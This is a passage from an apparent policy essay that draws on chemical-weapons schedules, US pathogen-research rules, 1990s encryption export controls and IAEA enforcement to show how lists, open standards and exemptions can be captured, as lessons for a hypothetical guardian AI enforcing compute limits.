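In November 2019 the conference adopted the joint proposal together with a modified version of Russia's, but recorded them as separate decisions, OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) and OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). They took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the Salisbury attack and nine years after the advisers first looked into the matter.

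This was slow, but it left a public record of who had proposed each change and who had objected. The years of inaction before 2018 left much less of a record. It is reasonable not to list a chemical whose structure is unverified, but the people best able to verify the structures were those who had made the agents. Britain alleged that Russia had failed for many years to declare a weapons programme dating from the 1970s. If so, Russia helped keep the agents off the list by staying silent. A guardian with sensors in every laboratory would depend less on such declarations.

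In August 2020, two months after the new entries took effect, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Laboratories identified a nerve agent that was on none of the schedules, although its structure combined features of several newly listed chemicals. Whoever chose it may have wanted to avoid the list or may simply have had it available, but the general ban covered it either way. Kelle concluded that lists are inherently limited as a way to carry out a general prohibition, and he urged governments to reaffirm and clarify the criterion at their 2023 review conference.

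### The law-enforcement exemption

A ban based on purpose has to specify which purposes are acceptable, and each works as an exemption. The treaty's permitted purposes include law enforcement, "including domestic riot control". Governments agree that this allows police to use tear gas, but they have disagreed about whether it also allows stronger drugs that act on the central nervous system and can make people unconscious. In 2002 Russian forces filled a Moscow theatre with such drugs to end a siege, and more than 100 hostages died.

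The argument was partly about what to call these chemicals. Delegates at the treaty's 2013 review conference discussed them as "incapacitants". According to CBW Events (2019), in its daily reports from the conference that listed the Novichoks, Australia suggested in 2014 that this word was limiting the debate and proposed "CNS-acting chemicals", after the central nervous system. The newer term describes only what the drug does to the body, without making it sound like a police tool as "incapacitant" does.

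In December 2021 the treaty's members decided by majority vote that using these chemicals as aerosols is inconsistent with law enforcement. For the 24 years before that, governments could interpret the treaty in incompatible ways, and a government that wanted to use such a drug was in practice the first to judge whether it could. A guardian would have to adopt one interpretation from the start, and whoever supplied it would settle the dispute for every police force in the world without amending the treaty.

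### From a list of pathogens to a standard of danger

American policy on risky pathogen research has moved from a list to a standard, then to a mixture of the two, and back towards a standard. In 2012 the government listed 15 agents and toxins and seven kinds of experiment. The policy could require special oversight of a federally funded project only if the project involved an item from each list. That was easy to check, but the 15 agents included no coronaviruses, so the policy did not cover an experiment to make a relative of the SARS virus more transmissible.

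In 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services added a framework with no list of agents. The department's funding agencies had to refer any proposal "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen to a review group. The term roughly meant a pathogen that was likely to spread widely and cause severe disease, and that someone had made more transmissible or virulent. The department exempted surveillance and vaccine development, even when they involved such modifications. Only a few projects reached the review group.

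Outsiders could not tell whether few projects were reviewed because few were dangerous or because officials read the words narrowly. In *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, urged the department to develop and document a standard for "reasonably anticipated". That phrase in the framework decided which proposals went to review. The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says* reported that little was known even about who was in the review group. The small number of reviews is therefore not proof of either good conduct or capture.

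*United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) combined a list with an open-ended standard. Category 1 used a much longer list of agents, together with nine experimental outcomes, such as greater resistance to treatment. The policy also defined the disputed phrase "reasonably anticipated" to mean that relevant experts would expect an outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". Category 2 was open-ended and covered certain experiments with any pathogen, listed or not, that was likely to spread uncontrollably among humans and cause "moderate to severe" disease. The 2017 framework had required a pathogen to be highly virulent, so the new wording lowered the threshold.

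Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that the final rules were narrower than a proposal that had worried many scientists the year before. Capture theory predicts that a regulated profession will obtain such changes, but honest consultation could also produce them. Both texts were public, so anyone could compare them.

### Open wording in practice, 2025 to 2026

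The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order against "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a biological agent more harmful in specified ways. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that several experts called the order's wording vague and overly broad.

Officials soon disagreed about how to apply it. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) asked staff at its infectious disease institute to identify projects that could potentially meet the definition. The staff drew up a list, then removed the projects they judged didn't meet it. NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause. NIH called the staff's assessment inappropriate in a public statement, which OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered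 for Pause* reproduces.

The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns on tuberculosis, counted more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them for work on the disease. The American Society for Microbiology wrote to NIH on behalf of 40 organisations to protest that some of the research had long been recognised as essential to public health (ASM, 2025).

The 2024 policy had named the tuberculosis bacterium as an exception to its agent list, so bringing it under Category 1 would have required deleting that exception. Under the order's open wording, officials could halt tuberculosis research by reading a definition cautiously. The episode shows how much a standard's effect can depend on who applies it, but it isn't evidence of capture, because there is no sign that a rival laboratory gained or that anyone sought an advantage. The public learned of the disagreement because NIH chose to announce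 it.

The current rules are in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026. The policy drops the list of agents but keeps a list of seven outcomes, though officials describe the change as a shift from a list-based approach to a risk-based one. The government will not fund research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of these outcomes and could have "significant negative societal consequences". The definition of a biological agent covers any microbe that can spoil food, including bread mould, so officials have to rely mainly on the phrase about consequences to separate dangerous research from harmless research. When they apply it, they should also weigh any benefit to the development of medical countermeasures.

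A project that merely "could potentially" produce one of the outcomes may still go ahead after review. The word "substantial" separates a banned project from a reviewable one, but the government's definitions do not specify how large a risk must be to count as substantial. In *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the health department's preparedness agency (ASPR) promises "a single, clear standard" in place of "complex and subjective" policies. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has advocated stricter controls, thinks officials could implement the policy in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' digest *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

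Under the new rules, researchers must first judge their own proposals and attest in writing whether the definition applies. An independent review body then examines the doubtful cases and may audit up to a quarter of the proposals whose researchers reported no problem. The body must publish its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, which partly answers the auditors' complaint about the 2017 group. But the funding agencies set up the body and can reject its advice.

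Two features of the policy would matter a great deal if they were applied to a guardian AI. Agency heads can request a review within 30 days, instead of the usual 90, for research that is "critical to national security" and whose potential benefits exceed its risks. The review body must report publicly each year but leave out information that might compromise national security, so outsiders may never learn how it handled the projects reviewed on the shorter schedule.

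The policy also depends on a new list of foreign countries, institutions and individuals "of concern". Officials will not fund life sciences research that involves these parties abroad, however harmless the research is. Purely computational research is exempt from the ban, even when it designs novel biological agents, unless it involves a listed party. There may be sound security reasons for this, but it means the government could fund one of two identical computer models and have to refuse the other because of who was involved. Even if a listing body stopped naming technologies, it could redirect a guardian AI just as effectively by naming people.

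Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue their guidance, and funding for potentially dangerous projects remains suspended until the guidance and the review system are in place. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that federal policy mostly does not cover privately funded research. The rules therefore also contain a large exemption based on the source of funding.

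### How each form invites capture

A list can favour somebody by what it leaves out. It can also go out of date, especially if it relies on a number, as with key lengths in the encryption controls of the 1990s and compute thresholds in AI laws today. A developer who knows exactly what the list covers can design a product that falls just outside it.

The great advantage of a list is that changes to it leave evidence. Comparing two versions can show the shift in policy that Carpenter and Moss look for. But a firm that benefits from a gap in the list needs only to prevent an amendment, and an amendment that nobody proposes leaves no evidence. For example, an outsider looking at the chemical schedules between 2011 and 2018 would have seen no change.

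Open-ended standards handle new threats better than lists do. They covered the unlisted agents in Salisbury and in the Navalny case, and a standard of pandemic danger could cover coronaviruses that the American list of 2012 had missed. But people can change what a standard means without changing its wording. Standards also give applicants a reason to distort facts that only they know, such as how they expect a project to turn out.

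A guardian would remove some of these problems, because it would not overlook a case through haste or ignorance and could give every applicant the same scrutiny. But it would apply a slanted interpretation just as consistently. At NIH, the staff and their deputy director disagreed, and their disagreement came to light. If a guardian replaced all the officials who apply a standard, there might be nobody left inside the system to interpret it differently.

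### A list with a catch-all clause

A listing body might hope to get the benefits of both forms by adding a catch-all clause, which extends the list to anything that fits a general description of the danger. Many export-control laws have one, so a company needs a licence even for unlisted equipment if it knows the buyer wants it for a weapons programme. Category 2 of the American policy of 2024 worked much the same way.

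In the earlier example of the 10^27 limit on training runs, a guardian that follows only the list must stop both the rival's run of 1.2 × 10^27 operations and the builders' run of 3 × 10^27. The listing body can exempt the builders by leaving part of their run out of the count, but this requires an amendment, and anyone can redo the calculation. The rival can also avoid the limit if it finds a method that trains an equally capable model with half the computation, which would reduce its run to 0.6 × 10^27 operations and make it legal.

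Now suppose the definition is an open-ended standard that tells the guardian to stop any run posing an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. The listing body has privately told the guardian to accept no more than 0.5 per cent. The guardian estimates the risk at 0.8 per cent for the rival's run and 1.5 per cent for the builders', so it would stop both. The body then sends further guidance to subtract any risk that a project's safety research would remove elsewhere. The guardian credits the builders with 1.1 percentage points, which leaves 0.4 per cent, and lets them proceed. The rival gets no credit and has to stop. The credit may be correct, and it resembles the way American officials now weigh medical benefits when they decide whether research is dangerous. But the published definition has not changed, so outsiders have no reason to ask for the calculation.

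If the list has a catch-all clause, the guardian must stop every run above 10^27 operations and any smaller run that is equally dangerous. The clause can only add to what the list forbids, so even a lenient reading of it cannot permit the builders' run, which is over the limit. The builders need the amendment to the counting rule, which brings their total under the limit, and they need the guardian to find that the run is not equally dangerous, although the run itself has not changed. Getting both decisions is harder than getting one, and at least the amendment would be public.

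The clause protects the rival less. The guardian may now stop the rival's more efficient run even though, at 0.6 × 10^27, it is below the limit. If the model would be just as capable, that is probably the right result. But the clause also gives the listing body a way to stop projects it never listed, and its guidance on what counts as "equally dangerous" could be strict for the rival and lenient for the builders. The published list and the record of stopped runs would not reveal such a bias, so an investigator would also need the guardian's assessments of the runs it examined under the clause and allowed to continue.

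## Case history: encryption as a controlled weapon in the 1990s

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of encryption software as if it were a weapon. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a string of binary digits (bits), can read it. Banks need it to protect payments, but foreign armies and terrorists can use it too. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, wanted to slow the spread of encryption. The export rules contained a threat definition, a threshold and exemptions. Lawsuits and official inquiries revealed much about how officials used them.

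### Who decided what counted as a munition

How hard a product was to export depended on which of two lists it was on. The State Department ran the Munitions List, for items "inherently military in character", and the Commerce Department ran a list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study Congress requested, explains how the lists differed. State could take as long as it liked over a munitions licence, refuse it on grounds as general as the national interest, and withhold its reasons. Commerce had 120 days and could refuse only on specific grounds. Until 1983 every encryption product needed its own licence from State. The government then moved some kinds to Commerce, such as products that only check passwords, but most software that kept messages secret remained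 a munition.

The law let the president decide what went on the Munitions List, and the president had delegated this to the State Department. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, also had to agree to changes. In practice, the NSA made much of the decision itself. According to GAO's *Communications Privacy* (1993), it carried out the technical review that determined which list a product belonged on and whether a munitions item could be exported. State checked each decision against earlier ones and could add restrictions for foreign policy reasons. The government kept most of the detailed criteria secret, so companies had to infer them from past approvals and refusals.

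In November 1990 the president ordered the State Department to give up jurisdiction over dual-use items unless this would endanger significant national security interests. GAO's *Export Controls* records Commerce's argument that State and Defense should have to prove the danger. State at first agreed with Defense to keep jurisdiction over encryption software, but in January 1992 it proposed to transfer mass-market programs, the kind sold in shops, because it thought nobody could control them. GAO found that the NSA appealed to a senior State Department official and won.

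The State Department and the NSA also stretched the definition without amending it. They claimed control over programs that contained no encryption but had a "socket" where users could plug in their own, although the regulations did not mention such programs.

The State Department sometimes refused export licences that the NSA was willing to grant. When an American bank wanted encryption for a branch in China, the department delayed the export because of China's human rights record, and a Swiss firm won the contract. The controls were mainly meant to protect intelligence gathering, but because encryption was on the same list as guns and tanks, officials could also use them to punish foreign governments.

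### Key length as a threshold

The simplest attack on encryption is to try every key. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each added bit doubles the work. Going from 40 bits to 56 doubles it 16 times, and 2^16 is 65,536. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested about 830,000 keys a second on a single $83,000 computer. At that speed, a full search would take:

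| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days |
| 41 bits | 2.2 trillion | 31 days |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 2,750 years |
| 64 bits | 18 million trillion | 700,000 years |

On average, an attacker finds the key halfway through the search. The student broke a 40-bit message in eight days. The French researcher Damien Doligez had done the same in the summer of 1995 with about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers, and he pointed out that many people had access to as much computing power.

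These times shrink as computers improve. If speeds double every 18 months, as the National Research Council assumed, an extra 16 bits should hold off an attacker with a fixed budget for 24 years longer. The real margin was much smaller, because attackers pooled their computers or built special ones. Volunteers pooling their computers over the internet broke a 56-bit key in 1997. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke one in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000. Two years earlier, the council had expected 56 bits to be good enough for most purposes for another decade.

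A fixed key length gets weaker every year, so anyone who wanted exported encryption to be weak only had to delay the next revision of the export rule.

### The 40-bit arrangement of 1992

After the NSA defeated the State Department's proposal, the government reached a compromise with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group. From July 1992, mass-market programs with 40-bit keys could move quickly to the Commerce Department's list. The National Research Council found no specific analytical basis for the 40-bit figure and thought it most likely came from political bargaining. Many outside observers assumed that the NSA allowed exports only of encryption it could easily break.

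A program qualified automatically only if it used RC2 or RC4, two ciphers owned by the American company RSA Data Security, so manufacturers who wanted the quick route had to buy a licence from RSA. Another condition set a 512-bit limit on the public keys that programs used to exchange secret keys. Public keys have to be much longer than secret ones to be equally strong. The State Department published the detailed conditions in a newsletter instead of the Federal Register, where the government prints its regulations, and could change them without inviting public comment.

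RSA's advantage resembles those Stigler described, in which a safety rule also gives a particular firm a protected market. But RSA's president, Jim Bidzos, was one of the best-known opponents of the government's encryption policy, and the council's account does not indicate that the company sought the advantage. Carpenter and Moss would not accept the benefit alone as proof of capture.

Under the arrangement, the National Security Council, which advises the president, was also to meet software companies twice a year to hear their concerns, including whether keys should be longer.

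The export threshold also affected Americans, whom it was not meant to restrict. They could legally use encryption of any strength within the United States, but companies disliked the cost of selling two versions of a product. Netscape, which made an early web browser, sold a version with strong encryption in shops and offered a weaker one for download, because people abroad could download it too. Most of its American users chose the download and so got the weaker encryption.

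### Exemptions for banks and American companies

Products designed only for banking or money transactions could use encryption of any strength. By informal practice, banks could also usually get licences for stronger encryption in their other communications, as could American-controlled companies. A foreign manufacturer generally could not get a licence for the same program and purpose.

There was a good case for exempting banks. Officials thought the world's financial system deserved strong protection, and banks were the main customers for encryption when the exemption began. But the exemption may also have weakened opposition to the threshold, since some of the richest users of encryption had less reason to object.

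The informal exemptions were not in the regulations, so sellers often could not find out beforehand whether a customer counted as American-controlled. Officials told the council that they approved nearly all applications, but companies replied that they didn't apply if preliminary talks had gone badly. Some companies feared that officials would treat their next application less favourably if they criticised the rules openly, so they gave their views to the council only in confidence. A guardian AI's licensing record could mislead investigators in the same way. If a listing body privately discouraged applicants it did not favour, the record would show a high approval rate and few complaints.

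### Licences in exchange for access to keys

The government also tried to make strong encryption acceptable by keeping a way to read it. In 1992 the telephone company AT&T announced a phone with 56-bit encryption. The following April the White House proposed an alternative, the Clipper chip, partly to head off a mass market in such phones. The chip used a secret NSA cipher, and the government would arrange for a copy of each chip's key to be stored so that police with legal authority could decrypt calls. According to the National Research Council, nearly all the written comments opposed the plan, but the government adopted it as a voluntary standard in February 1994. AT&T put the chip in its phone. In 1995 the administration offered to relax export controls on software with keys of up to 64 bits, again on condition that someone held copies of the keys.

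The council made its own recommendations in 1996. Thirteen of its 16 committee members had security clearances, and they concluded that the public could debate encryption policy sensibly without the secret details. The committee wanted the government to relax the controls but not abolish them. It recommended that products with 56-bit keys be easy to export, and that the limit rise as technology advanced. It also recommended making stronger products available to a list of approved companies that agreed to hand over decrypted information in response to lawful requests.

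The administration adopted the 56-bit figure, but for two years from January 1997 companies could export 56-bit products under renewable six-month licences only if they committed themselves to developing "key recovery", which lets a third party reconstruct a user's key. Two companies with equally strong programs could therefore get different answers, depending on what they had promised to build next. The condition was public, but a company's promise did not change how dangerous its exported product was. The government was using an exemption to win support for a policy that Congress had not enacted.

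### A book, a disk and three lawsuits

In 1994 the engineer Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that included the source code (the human-readable text) of several encryption programs. The department said the book was not a munition. Karn then asked about a disk containing the same code, and the department said the disk was one. He appealed twice within the department, lost both times, and sued.

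In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), District Judge Richey ruled for the government. Congress had barred courts from reviewing what was on the Munitions List, and he held that this also barred them from reviewing whether the list covered a particular product. He did consider Karn's constitutional claims, but found it rational to treat the book and the disk differently because using the code in the book took more time and effort. He would not examine Karn's argument that the ciphers were already widely available abroad, because he regarded the danger of spreading encryption as a matter for the president to judge.

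Cryptographers ridiculed the distinction between printed code and code on disk, and one commenter asked whether officials thought terrorists couldn't type. The National Research Council found some logic in it. Typing in the code added an obstacle and a chance of error, and allowing export of the disk would have made it hard to refuse similar software.

At the end of 1996 the president moved non-military encryption to the Commerce list, as companies had wanted for years. The change helped them less than they might have expected, as GAO's *Bureau of Export Administration* (1997) notes that certain encryption items still needed a licence for every destination except Canada. An appeals court sent Karn's case back for reconsideration under the new rules without overturning Richey's decision. James Lewis, a Commerce official, then issued a new classification of the disk and cited that decision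 to defend the rules.

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he could publish it. The department told him he needed a licence for the source code, the instructions in plain English and his academic paper, though it dropped the requirement for the paper after he sued. District judge Marilyn Patel ruled in his favour, and in August 1997 she barred the government from enforcing the rules against him or anyone else who wanted to publish the program. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that she soon suspended that order while the government appealed.

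In May 1999 an appeals panel upheld her decision by two votes to one, with Judge Nelson dissenting. *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (Fletcher, Bright and Nelson, 1999) held that the rules were an unconstitutional restraint on speech and gave officials "boundless discretion". They could refuse a licence whenever an export might be inconsistent with national security and foreign policy interests, and had no more specific guidance. Commerce also denied encryption the usual exceptions for software that was already public or available from foreign sources.

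That opinion is no longer law, because the court's chief judge withdrew it on 30 September 1999 after a majority of the judges voted to rehear the case (Hug, 1999). The government announced new rules before the rehearing could take place, according to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. Bernstein challenged the new rules in 2002, but a judge dismissed the case the following year because Bernstein faced no concrete threat of enforcement.

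Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on the web for a course. He lost in the district court in 1998. In April 2000 an appeals court held that the Constitution protects source code as speech. It sent the case back for reconsideration under the new rules and did not strike down the controls. Of the three cases, only Junger's left an appeals court precedent on whether code is speech.

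No court decided whether 40 or 56 bits was the right limit, or whether encryption belonged on a list of weapons. Bernstein and Junger succeeded as far as they did because source code can count as speech. If a guardian stopped a laboratory from running a computation, the laboratory would probably find that argument harder to use.

### Liberalisation and the weak keys it left behind

In late 1998 the government dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products. In January 2000 it allowed exports of encryption products with any key length to most non-government customers after a single technical review, though not to embargoed countries. It also exempted publicly available source code from licensing. Some review and reporting requirements remained.

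Many websites and browsers kept supporting 512-bit export keys after the government dropped the limit, so that they could still communicate with older software. In 2015, 15 years after the limit ended, researchers described two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, in which someone positioned between a browser and a website could trick them into using these weak keys, break the encryption, and read or alter the traffic. Both attacks affected American users. Repealing a bad threshold may not undo its effects if people have already built it into their products.

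### A second definition that covered too much

The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 governments that coordinate their export controls, had a similar problem with a different technology. In December 2013 its members agreed to control systems for creating, delivering or operating "intrusion software", roughly software that evades a device's defences to take data or change how programs run. They wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. But researchers who look for security flaws write code that does the same things, and they often need to send it abroad to get the flaws fixed.

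In May 2015, Commerce proposed rules to carry out the agreement. Security researchers and companies protested that they would need licences for ordinary defensive work, so the government shelved the proposal and reopened talks with the other members. In December 2017, the members agreed to exempt technology that people exchange to report flaws or respond to attacks.

Many of the objectors worked for companies that sell security products, so they had a commercial interest in narrowing the definition. They were also right that it covered work its drafters had not meant to restrict. Correcting the definition took four years, even though experts were free to criticise the text and governments were willing to reopen it. During that time, a guardian AI that enforced such a definition perfectly could have stopped much of the research that keeps computers safe.

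### Capture by an agency or by an industry

The NSA arguably captured the definition of a munition. It judged products by secret criteria, defeated the department officially in charge of the list, and benefited when foreigners used weak encryption. Carpenter and Moss ask for an independent measure of the public interest, and the National Research Council supplies one. Its committee, most of whose members had access to the secret evidence, concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. Policy remained stricter than that conclusion supported, and the NSA's appeal in 1992 shows that the agency deliberately helped to keep it strict.

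It is unclear whether the NSA counts as a special interest. Slowing the spread of encryption was an official aim of the controls, and the public presumably gained something from the intelligence they preserved. It would be more accurate to say that one agency's legitimate aim outweighed privacy and commerce for longer than it should have. A guardian's listing body could develop the same bias if most of its technical advice came from a single security agency, even if none of its members sought private gain.

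An earlier dispute is a reason to be cautious in judging the NSA's motives. In the 1970s IBM designed the cipher that became the government's 56-bit Data Encryption Standard. On the NSA's advice, IBM shortened the key and kept some of the design criteria secret, and critics suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness. According to the GAO, Senate investigators concluded in 1978 that the agency had acted properly. The shorter key weakened the cipher, but some of the NSA's other changes appear to have strengthened it against an attack that few people outside the agency knew about.

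The opposite reading is that the software industry captured the decision to remove the controls. Companies had a large stake in exports and lobbied hard, and some of their evidence was poor. The National Research Council could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. Trusted Information Systems ran the best-known survey of encryption products. Its president, Steven Walker (1993), told Congress that the controls hurt several of the company's own products. By March 1996 the survey had counted 1,181 products worldwide, but the council noted that the company knew most of them only from brochures and had obtained physical copies of fewer than a tenth.

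Even so, the evidence that industry captured the outcome is weaker. Privacy groups and academics wanted the same change and had little to gain from software sales. The 2000 rules went further than the council had recommended, but the council had also said that the limit should rise with technology. By January 1999, attackers had broken a 56-bit key in less than a day. Liberalisation benefited both the industry and most people who used the internet.

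This case shows that officials can change what a control does through secret criteria, an outdated threshold and conditional exemptions, while largely following the law. One case cannot show how often this happens, and this one may not be typical, because the people affected included wealthy companies and academics who could sue, and they left an unusually full record. The case also does not show what ended the controls, because the lawsuits, lobbying, foreign competition and public code-breaking all happened within a few years of one another.

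Some of these pressures would be missing under a guardian AI. Foreign companies sold strong encryption and anyone could download it, which made the American controls look increasingly pointless. A guardian would leave no such gaps. Doligez and the student could also legally break 40-bit keys to show that they were too short. If a guardian's limit on training runs were too low, the most direct way to prove it would be to carry out a larger run safely, and the guardian would stop anyone who tried.

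## Case histories: unequal enforcement of nuclear and chemical weapons rules

A guardian AI would apply one set of rules everywhere. The treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons are a closer parallel to this than the encryption rules, which one government wrote and mostly applied to its own companies. The treaties bind most of the world's states, and international inspectors check whether members obey. Governments are the ones with a reason to bend the treaties' rules, and many sit on the bodies that interpret them. But any two states differ in some relevant way, so each apparent double standard below has at least one innocent explanation.

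### A definition that exempts five states

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which opened for signature in 1968, divides its members into two classes. Nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. All other members promise not to have nuclear weapons and accept inspections. A state belongs to the first class only if it made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, as the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done. That date was already 18 months past when the treaty opened, so no more states could qualify.

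The definition names no state and relies on a fact anyone can check, but in effect it exempts five parties. A similar rule for AI would let laboratories continue if they had trained a model with more than 10^27 operations before a certain date, and forbid everyone else to start. The United States and the Soviet Union controlled the wording because they drafted most of the treaty. The exempt states also control revisions, because any amendment needs the approval of all five.

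The best innocent explanation is that the five exempted states would never have joined a treaty that disarmed them at once. Exempting them may have been necessary to stop the weapons spreading to others, and the treaty does commit its members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. This explains the exemption in 1968 better than it explains the lack of an end date. The people who set up a guardian might face the same bargain if they needed the consent of laboratories that already had dangerous systems.

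### Who decides that a state has broken the rules

Members without nuclear weapons sign a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They must declare their nuclear material and let inspectors verify it. Goldschmidt (2009), who used to run the agency's safeguards department, sets out in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* what should happen when a state fails to do this. Inspectors report the failure to the director general, who passes it to the Board of Governors, a group of 35 governments. The Board formally finds the state non-compliant, calls on it to correct the failure, and reports the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

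New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* points out that the last step is compulsory, because under the agency's statute the Board "shall", not "may", report non-compliance. But the statute does not define non-compliance, and Goldschmidt notes that the Board need not make a finding if it thinks the circumstances don't warrant one. A Board that wants to avoid reporting non-compliance can therefore decline to find it. The governments on the Board control this step by deciding, case by case, what counts as a violation.

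### South Korea, Egypt and Iran

In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at a state research institute had used lasers to enrich uranium four years earlier. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that fuels reactors at low concentrations and bombs at high ones. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) records that the scientists made only 200 milligrams, enriched to an average of about 10 per cent and a maximum of 77 per cent. The agency's threshold for a bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, more than 100,000 times as much. Scientists had also run an undeclared experiment in 1982 to separate plutonium, the other main bomb material. The government said it had not known about or authorised any of this work.

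The agency praised South Korea's active cooperation, but it came late. Inspectors had found traces of plutonium in samples from 1997 and raised the matter in 1999, but South Korea did not acknowledge the experiment until March 2004. It refused two requests to visit its laser centre, in December 2002 and April 2003. When it finally let inspectors in, it did not let them take samples, and it still denied that the laser enrichment programme had used nuclear material.

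The Egyptian case began when the agency's staff noticed that scientific publications described undeclared work. Egypt had failed to report imported uranium, several facilities, and experiments in which it irradiated and dissolved uranium, which are steps toward making plutonium. Iran had concealed much more, including tests of centrifuges, the machines most countries use to enrich uranium. The table compares the three cases, mostly using Goldschmidt's figures.

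| | South Korea | Egypt | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared material | About 154 kg of uranium metal, including 3.5 kg for laser enrichment | 67 kg of uranium tetrafluoride, 3 kg of uranium metal, some fuel rods enriched to 10% | About 400 kg each of uranium tetrafluoride and uranium dioxide, 30 kg of uranium metal, 1.6 kg of uranium hexafluoride |
| Signs of a military role | None | None | A military purpose was plausible |
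| Director general's wording | "Failures" to report, a matter of "serious concern" | "Failures" to report, a matter of "concern" | "Breaches of its obligation to comply" |
| Board's response | Statement by the chair, November 2004 | Statement by the chair, early 2005 | Finding of non-compliance, September 2005; report to the Security Council, February 2006 |

The IAEA (2004) announced that its Board shared the director general's "serious concern" about South Korea but noted that the quantities were not significant and welcomed the country's corrective actions. The Board made no finding against South Korea or Egypt and reported neither to the Security Council. According to Kerr's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, it voted 27 to three, with five abstentions, to report Iran.

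Some critics consider this favouritism. Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) argues that South Korea had admitted every kind of violation that inspectors had found in Iran up to 2003. It compares the 3.5 kilograms of uranium in South Korea's enrichment experiments with 8 kilograms in similar Iranian experiments. The article exaggerates the similarity. It says South Korea ran at least ten enrichment experiments, but the IAEA's count of ten included tests that only evaporated uranium or studied its spectrum. South Korea had also dismantled its enrichment equipment, while Iran was building a centrifuge plant.

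Goldschmidt's criticism is more careful and harder to answer. He accepts that the Egyptian and Iranian cases were very different, and that neither Egypt nor South Korea showed signs of military involvement or a policy of concealment. These facts justify a milder response, but he doesn't think they justify withholding the finding, because both states had plainly failed to comply with their agreements over many years.

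The Board had used a milder response with Libya a few months earlier. Libya admitted in December 2003 that it had been running a secret weapons programme, and then gave it up. The Board found Libya in non-compliance but reported it to the Security Council "for information purposes only" and commended its cooperation. The Council imposed no penalty. South Korea's cooperation can therefore explain why it escaped sanctions, but not why the Board avoided the term "non-compliance" in its case.

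Politics probably explains part of it. *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (Findlay, 2015) describes how South Korea lobbied intensely in Washington against a referral that would put it in the same category as North Korea and Iran. Officials on the State Department's Korea desk also wanted to protect an ally. John Bolton, a senior colleague, suggested that a referral could help South Korea prove it was not seeking weapons, though some suspected that he wanted a precedent to use against Iran. The American ambassador eventually told the Board that South Korea's violation was not worth reporting.

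The lobbying is the kind of deliberate influence that Carpenter and Moss require as evidence of capture, but whether it changed the result is less clear. Mohamed ElBaradei, the director general, already favoured matching the response to the seriousness of the case and regarded the American position on South Korea as a vindication. In 2002 he had called for "zero tolerance" of non-compliance in all cases.

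### Leniency as a bargaining tool

Iran had also benefited from leniency. In October 2003 it promised the foreign ministers of Britain, France and Germany that it would suspend enrichment and accept stricter inspections. In November the Board responded to a damning report on Iran's past conduct with a resolution, but it did not declare Iran non-compliant or refer the case to the Security Council. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) considers that failure a damaging precedent. Even after finding Iran non-compliant in September 2005, the Board twice put off reporting it to the Security Council, which the American delegation described as giving Iran another chance to choose diplomacy (*U.S. Statement to the IAEA Board of Governors on Iran Resolution*, Iran Watch, 2006). Iran restarted work on its centrifuges in January 2006, and the Board reported the case the next month.

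Most of the violations in the 2003 report later led to the finding. The main change in between was in Iran's willingness to suspend its programme. The Board was using the finding to bargain, much as American officials had used export licences to obtain promises of key recovery. This may have been good diplomacy, but it meant that whether a state had officially broken the rules depended partly on what it would agree to do next.

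The director general, ElBaradei, had some of the same power. In 2007 and 2008 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium in Egypt, and an Egyptian ambassador accused the agency of incompetence or bad faith for discussing them in public. ElBaradei, who was Egyptian, threatened to give the Board a detailed account of the incompetence his staff had met in Egypt. Findlay writes that a conciliatory letter arrived within days. ElBaradei made no special report to the Board, and the particles appeared only in the agency's annual review. He said he had treated Egypt like any other country, and colleagues thought he had been keen to pursue the earlier case.

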